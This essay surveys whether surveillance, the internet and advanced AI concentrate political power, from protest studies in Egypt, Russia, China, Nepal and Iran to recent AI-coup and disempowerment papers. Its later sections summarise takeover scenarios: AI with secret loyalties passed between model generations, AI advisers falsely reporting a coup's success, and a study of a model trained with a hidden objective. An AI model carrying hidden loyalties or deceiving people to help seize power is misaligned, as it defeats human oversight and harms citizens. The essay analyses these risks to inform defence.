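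Recordings by bystanders have sometimes worked as Brin hoped. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes, and a jury convicted the officer of murder. Cameras that the police control seem to do less. David Yokum and colleagues, in *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2019), followed 2,224 officers in Washington and found no detectable difference in the use of force, or in complaints from the public, between officers with cameras and those without.

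People who watch officials may also depend on a company that officials can pressure, the sort of bottleneck Pool had warned about. In 2025 many Americans used an iPhone app called ICEBlock to report where they had seen immigration agents. In October the attorney general demanded that Apple remove the app from its store, saying it endangered the agents, and Apple did so the same day.

### Forecasts without a winner

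Other writers doubted that the technology would favour either side. David Ronfeldt, a political scientist at RAND, invented the word "cyberocracy" for rule by way of information. He expected access to networks and databases to replace large budgets and staffs as a source of officials' power. Successful officials would bypass the usual channels and consult people outside government. Ronfeldt thought nobody could yet say whether the result would be a new kind of democracy, a new kind of totalitarianism or a mixture.

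His examples from Washington show technology both concentrating and spreading power. Better communications in the White House from the 1960s onwards let presidents' staff conduct diplomacy without telling the officials responsible for it. Computers in Congress helped ordinary members challenge committee chairmen, who had previously known much more than they did. But members also used the computers' databases to get re-elected, which made all of them harder to remove.

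Philip Agre, who taught information studies in Los Angeles, offered a more general explanation in *Real-Time Politics* (2002). He argued that the internet amplifies existing forces and changes nothing by itself, because people use it to pursue goals they already have, in ways their institutions have taught them. For example, the people who read most about politics online were mostly those who already cared about politics.

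Unlike the reinforcement thesis, Agre's account leaves open who will gain. He thought many forces would grow at once and some would conflict, so the old balance might break. Cheaper opinion research, for instance, helps both parties find the voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. It also helps the party that controls electoral boundaries draw safe districts. In elections to Congress, the second effect had far outweighed the first.

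Suppose a government's opponents can organise eight protests a week and the police can break up ten. If the internet lets the opponents organise three times as many and the police break up only twice as many, the police will stop 20 of the 24 protests. Four will go ahead, although the technology has helped both sides. If the police later triple their original capacity, they can stop all 24.

In his 2017 essay *The Quick vs. the Strong*, Schneier argued that dissidents and criminals usually benefit first from a new technology because they can adopt it quickly. Governments and large companies are slower, but they have more power to amplify once they learn to use it. He thought the trend in 2017 favoured the strong and might reverse again.

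The weakness of the amplification model is that it can explain almost any result afterwards. To predict a result, someone would have to measure the forces beforehand, and Agre admitted that nobody had enough information to add them all up.

### The hopes of 2011

Wael Ghonim, a marketing manager at Google, told an interviewer that to liberate a society, people just needed the internet. He had set up a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young man whom Egyptian police beat to death in Alexandria in June 2010. The page gained hundreds of thousands of followers and called for a protest on 25 January 2011. Three days after the protest the government cut off nearly all internet access, but the crowds kept growing. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

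The writer Evgeny Morozov had argued the opposite a few weeks earlier in *The Net Delusion* (2011). He wrote that Western officials and journalists noticed how the internet helped protesters but overlooked how it helped the governments those protesters opposed. Many newspapers called Iran's 2009 protests a Twitter revolution, but Al Jazeera could confirm only about 60 active Twitter accounts in Tehran. The Iranian authorities put photographs of protesters online and asked the public to identify the people in them.

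Morozov thought governments could use the internet for censorship, propaganda and surveillance at once. Police had once tortured activists to learn whom they knew, but could now look at their friend lists online. Clerks of the Okhrana, the tsarist secret police, had compiled such lists by hand. Morozov also expected most people to use the internet for entertainment, as Huxley might have predicted, and to become less interested in politics.

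Events in Egypt seem to support both men's arguments. Mubarak fell after the army abandoned him, and in 2013 the army overthrew his elected successor. The general who led that coup, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, still rules the country and has jailed many people for what they wrote online. Ghonim later said publicly that he had been wrong about the internet.

Social media did increase protest, however. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova measured the effect in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), a study of the Russian protests against election fraud in December 2011. Cities where many people used VK, Russia's main social network, might differ from other cities in many ways, so the researchers used chance differences in how early VK reached each city. VK's founder first invited fellow students at his university in St Petersburg, so the network spread earlier to the cities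 those students came from. The researchers compared these cities with ones that had sent students a few years before or after.

A 10% increase in the number of VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. Yet VK did not turn people against the government, and support for the government was slightly higher where VK was more common. The network apparently helped existing opponents overcome the difficulty of finding one another, which La Boétie had described. Vladimir Putin still became president again in 2012, and by 2014 VK's founder had left and businessmen close to the Kremlin controlled the company.

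Pool's claim about information also has some support. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with the spread of fast mobile internet. Approval of the government fell as mobile internet reached a region, and it fell most where the government censored newspapers and television. Approval did not fall where the government also censored the internet. In Europe, the lost support helped populist parties that opposed the established ones.

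### China's answer to Shultz

In March 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall, but the government managed it fairly well. Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* concludes that China "defeated the internet in a direct contest of wills" while growing rich through trade. The essay is a warning, not an empirical study, but it identifies what Shultz missed: China let its companies use the new technology while blocking many foreign sites and making domestic ones police their users.

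In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of officials online. The censors mainly deleted posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, including posts that supported the government. The researchers had collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could reach them, and later checked which ones had disappeared.

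Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) starts from the premise that a dictator does not know who the serious opponents are, so must buy off everybody with public services. Suppose 1,000 people in a county of a million would organise a revolt if they could. Better services might cost $20 a person, or $20 million in total. Arresting the 1,000 at $5,000 each would cost $5 million, but the government can do this only if it can identify them.

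Xu tested the theory on Chinese counties, which introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. He compared changes in spending and arrests between counties that had just introduced a system and counties that had not. After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. This is some of the best evidence for the dependence argument, because officials did less to please everyone else once they could find their opponents.

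The counties did not adopt the systems at random, and one already planning a crackdown might have bought a system early. Comparing changes would not correct for this, because it removes only constant differences between counties. Xu's results also cover only what local officials did. They do not show that the Communist Party would have been easier to remove without the systems.

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined news reports of about 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with records of nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, local governments bought more high-resolution cameras and more facial-recognition technology for their police.

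The study used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because people protest more on pleasant days and governments cannot control the weather. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. In the two years after winning its first contract, a firm also produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers, and became more likely to export. A government that buys surveillance to protect itself may therefore also help its industry, which is the opposite of what Shultz expected.

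These results rely on news reports, which miss many protests and might miss more in places with stricter policing. Local governments bought cameras at the same time, and may have hired police or tightened censorship, so facial recognition may not explain all of the results. Most Chinese protests are about local matters such as wages and land, and do not threaten the party.

In November 2022, crowds in several large Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the surveillance cameras, and some people called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police then used phone location data to find people who had been nearby. Within weeks the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protesters may have changed that policy, but they did not weaken the party's hold on power.

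### Nepal and Iran

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Young people were already angry about officials' children who showed off their wealth online. On 8 September they marched on parliament, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day as crowds burned the parliament building. Protesters then debated on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and backed former chief justice Sushila Karki, who became interim prime minister on 12 September.

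Iran's government faced nationwide protests from late December 2025. On 8 January 2026 it cut off almost all internet access, and its forces killed thousands of people over the following days. Some Iranians got videos out through smuggled satellite terminals, which the government tried to jam. The protests did not bring down the government.

The governments of Nepal and Iran both tried to block online communication, but large crowds still gathered. Nepal's army opened talks with the protesters after two days of violence, while Iran's security forces kept shooting. Phones had helped people gather, but they could not stop security forces from following orders.

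## How the older arguments compare with those about advanced AI

Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 because its security forces kept obeying orders. A year earlier, several groups of researchers had begun to warn about AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, so that a government would no longer need people to obey. They all used a version of the dependence argument, but they disagreed about who would end up in charge: a dictator, the head of an AI company, the people who already own most of the wealth, or nobody.

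### A coup without supporters

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) considered AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. It could also control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. They thought such AI might let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They did not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power.

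They calculated that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800, so even a million copies would work as many hours as nearly five million Americans.

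Davidson and colleagues feared that leaders would openly have such AI trained to put their orders first. In one of their scenarios, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a foreign rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody conspired to make them do so.

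AI could also have a secret loyalty, seeming to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company might order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that, until the army bought a version. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of work by engineers, who might have noticed and told somebody, but it becomes easier once AI does that work.

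The last danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves. They might use it to win elections by a landslide, take over the army's robots by hacking, or build weapons in secret. Raising a private army has always taken so many people and so much time that governments could find out and stop it, but an automated weapons factory would have no workers who could reveal the plan.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could also help plotters carry out a conventional coup. Singh found that officers tend to join the side they expect to win. If most officers consulted the same AI adviser, plotters who controlled it could make every copy report that the coup had already succeeded.

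Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other protections, that armies use AI from several independent developers. How well this works depends on how much of an army a plotter needs. Suppose an army buys its robots in equal numbers from five suppliers, and a plotter has a 10% chance of corrupting each supplier's robots. If the plotter needs three-fifths of the robots, the chance of success is under 1%, compared with 10% if the army had bought them all from one supplier. But Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. If one-fifth of the robots is enough, having five suppliers raises the plotter's chance to 41%. Using several suppliers therefore protects a government only if the uncorrupted robots would fight back.

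### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because none of them can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

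In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that lets them influence what companies make. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that did so would fear falling behind other countries, so each would have a reason to hand more work to AI.

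Attempts to fix one part of this problem can make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. The Triple Revolution committee's proposal for a guaranteed income had the same weakness, though the committee trusted democracy to deal with it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they decide less and less. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write laws and explain what they mean. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or land because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

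Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI might concentrate power in a few people, but they also want readers to consider that much of it might pass to AI systems. A president or company head who leaves every decision to AI may keep the title but lose the power, so this is not quite an argument that technology entrenches elites. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent such a loss of power to AI.

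The critique *Why do we need social singularity* (August 2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because, for much of the transition, people losing their jobs would still have votes, and AI companies would still need land, electricity and permission to build.

### When rulers stop investing in people

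*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a scenario that begins with a large company, which stops hiring junior employees because an AI system does their work for $10,000 a year each. As the systems improve, the company dismisses people from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, until AI does the managers' work too. Governments then collect most of their money from AI companies rather than from people's wages, so they have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals and fair courts.

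The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse" that is said to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies approached the shares that oil supplies in those two countries, other governments would face the incentives of an oil state.

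Ross and later researchers found that oil affects some governments much more than others. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that helps explain why. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only to 109, from 263.

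Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. A ruler who does not need people's work may therefore still treat them well out of fear. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear. If they are right, automation would be most dangerous when rulers also have these technologies.

Drago and Laine also argue that AI could keep an elite in place without any repression. Rich people and companies often lose to talented outsiders because talent is rare and hard to recognise, and the most talented people may not want to work for them. Anyone who can pay for the computers can copy an AI expert. The rich could then buy nearly everything that new companies now use to beat old ones, and the families that were rich when AI replaced human work might stay rich for good. In this argument challengers never get started,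 whereas most older writers asked how rulers would suppress them.

Wealth has not always protected its owners in this way. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with great advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example that Kulveit and colleagues take from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The landowners' kind of wealth was poorly suited to the new economy, and the same may be true for some of today's rich.

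### A machine that is supposed to refuse

Anthropic has tried to restore the possibility of refusal. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants the models to have. They accept the dependence argument, so they want Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

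Claude is supposed to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by its methods. Winning an election or selling a better product is fair, while fraud and coercion are not. Claude should also consider whether courts, voters and the press could still hold the winner to account, and whether the attempt depends on secrecy. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the arguments for it.

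Arendt feared robot soldiers because they could not refuse orders. A model that reliably refused would directly address that fear, but Claude is meant only to withhold its help. Askell and colleagues put support for appropriate human oversight above Claude's other ethical values, because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without anybody knowing. They say this does not mean "blind obedience". If Claude had strong evidence that plotters had taken over Anthropic, it should stop helping them but not deceive or sabotage them. General Xu Qinxian's refusal in 1989 was similar, and his superiors replaced him.

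Plotters could replace Claude too, with another company's model or a retrained version. The document covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that do not fully fit it. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. A few human officers in an army may refuse an order, but copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, so an army run by one model might refuse completely or not at all, depending on its training.

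### Old and new arguments compared

The recent writers cover all the needs that earlier writers thought technology might meet:

| What rulers need | An older argument | A recent argument |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Weizenbaum: computers could replace most of the people who listen to telephone calls | Kulveit and colleagues: AI could predict unrest and stop it before it starts |
| Force | Arendt: robot soldiers would free a ruler from the need for support | Davidson and colleagues: military robots could obey one person |
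| Labour | Drexler: a state with self-copying machines could discard its people | Drago and Laine: governments that live on AI revenue have little reason to invest in people |
| Administration | Burnham: managers would rule because production needs them | Drago and Laine: AI could replace the managers as well |
| Consent | Russell and Huxley: schools, propaganda and drugs could make people content | Kulveit and colleagues: AI could produce most of the culture that shapes what people want |
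| Succession | Caplan: rulers might live much longer, or screen their heirs for loyalty | Davidson and colleagues: AI could pursue a ruler's goals far into the future |

The older arguments differ most from those about AI on administration. Burnham expected power to pass to managers, but if AI can replace managers as easily as workers, as Drago and Laine expect, power would stay with owners and governments.

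The recent writers draw some of these ideas from older scholarship. Davidson and colleagues cite Svolik's study of authoritarian rule for the claim that even dictators rely on others, and Singh for the claim that soldiers often refuse to help with coups. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly on how the need for taxes and soldiers made states more responsive to their people. They take the comparison with oil states from a 1987 book by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. The recent writers also refer to one another. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier essay by Drago, and Drago and Laine link to the works by Davidson and Kulveit and their colleagues.

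Neither *AI-Enabled Coups* nor *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Arendt, Orwell, Drexler or Caplan. Their ideas of a robot army and a state that no longer needs its workers therefore seem to be independent of the older arguments. The older writers could still have influenced them indirectly, since people who have never read *Nineteen Eighty-Four* know what a telescreen is. *Gradual Disempowerment* does cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, but for a passage about evolution slowly eroding human values, not for his repressive global regime.

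Drago and Laine make an argument close to Orwell's rule about weapons, though they don't cite him. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riders could have the best weapons, and power became concentrated. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and inequality fell. Their source is *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), an article by MacInnes and colleagues on how competition between states shapes how they treat their people.

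### What advanced AI adds

Older machines, like the bureaucracy Weber described, served whoever controlled them. If developers trained an AI army to serve one person, it might not obey rivals who captured the palace. That would make a palace coup much less attractive, which matters because insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have. But the ruler would still depend on anyone who could retrain the AI.

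Machines with hidden loyalties are also a new possibility, though officials have always been able to hide theirs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, while the others could study its inner workings and training data. This supports the demand by Davidson and colleagues that auditors get full access. But these auditors knew there was something to find, and the people who hid it were not trying to seize power.

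Earlier technologies usually met only one of a ruler's needs. Drexler's assemblers were an exception, but nobody has built one. Advanced AI might meet all of a ruler's needs, and also repair and program the machines. Relying on one system would also be risky for the ruler, because a single flaw could let an enemy disable the army, the police and the tax office at once.

Wiener and Kaczynski worried about the owners of machines, but most older writers expected the state to benefit. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company could take power from the state. In their scenario, a company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and builds huge numbers of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the company's head orders the robots to make an army of small drones. Governments have so far been able to control very rich companies, as China did with Jack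 Ma's, so the scenario depends on the company growing faster than officials can react.

Speed matters for the other dangers as well. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI can improve itself, one project's AI could do more thinking about weapons in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years. A legislature could do little about a change that fast if it responded as slowly as Congress did to SHAMROCK, the copying of Americans' telegrams. The program ran for three decades before Congress found out, and Congress took another three years to pass FISA.

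### Who should have powerful AI

If the danger is that a few people control AI, an obvious remedy is to give many people access to it. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that better institutions alone would not be stable, because incentives would keep working against them. They therefore also want to spread decentralised technology that keeps people economically useful.

Others think spreading dangerous capabilities is the greater risk. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future invention might let a small group destroy civilisation. Suppose one person in a million would use AI to make a devastating weapon if they could. If 1,000 people have access to such AI, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 0.1%. If ten million people have access, it is almost certain that someone would. To reduce this risk, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt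 and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, much as they restrict nuclear material.

The two sides are partly talking about different capabilities. Davidson and colleagues want to share AI that is good at strategy and persuasion with the public, but want close government oversight of AI that designs weapons. Where wide release would be too dangerous, they suggest giving access to a limited number of people who do not answer to one another, such as legislators from several parties, auditors and a company's own employees. Drago and Laine want defences against AI catastrophes partly because fear of such catastrophes gives governments a reason to centralise AI. Neither proposal removes the trade-off for a capability that could let one person kill millions but could also help a government stay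 in power.

Surveillance raises a similar problem. Bostrom thought that preventing such an attack might require watching everybody all the time, though he recognised that a government could abuse this power. Davidson and colleagues want narrower surveillance, in which AI companies record how their staff and executives use the most capable systems, and people independent of those executives review the records. This is closer to Brin's cameras in the police station than to the telescreen. It could catch a company head planting a secret loyalty, but it would do much less against a president who could dismiss the reviewers.

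### Lepore on the people behind the machines

Jill Lepore, the historian of Simulmatics, thinks stories about machines taking over hide the people responsible. She described her new book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, in an August 2026 interview in Scientific American, *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. She defines the artificial state as a fantasy of a world beyond humans that companies are now trying to build. In it, people no longer consent to be governed. Machines govern them, corporations own the machines, and unelected people own the corporations.

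Lepore thinks some government machines help a society to function, such as those officials have used to count the census since the late nineteenth century. She dates the change for the worse to the start of this century, when Silicon Valley's belief that laws should not apply online began to shape the internet, then social media, then AI. She agrees with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang that the robot in the usual disaster story, which pursues one goal without pity, already exists as the modern corporation.

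She also blames ordinary citizens. She told Harvard FAS that someone who posts about politics but does not go to the polling station loses some commitment to living in a democracy. She drew explicitly on Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958), and was struck by Arendt's idea that totalitarianism and automation both make people superfluous.

Lepore's emphasis on choice usefully corrects forecasts in which AI arrives without anyone choosing it. But the researchers of 2025 did not blame machines either. Davidson and colleagues fear ambitious leaders, and Kulveit and colleagues fear the incentives that lead people to hand over decisions. Incentives are the harder problem for Lepore's argument, because a manager who refuses to automate may lose business to one who does.

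Reviews collected by Book Marks raised related objections. One reviewer thought Lepore was more interested in the history of ideas about machine rule than in the institutions that make it possible, and that her advice amounted to not surrendering judgement to machines. Another thought her call to unplug and reconnect with nature could only be a first step. A third found her portrait of the world that machines are replacing almost sentimental.

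Her best evidence that people can still choose is the fight over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. She told Scientific American that in 2026 American voters of both parties had been removing politicians who approved them. AI companies may one day need very few workers, but in 2026 they still needed local officials' approval to build data centres.
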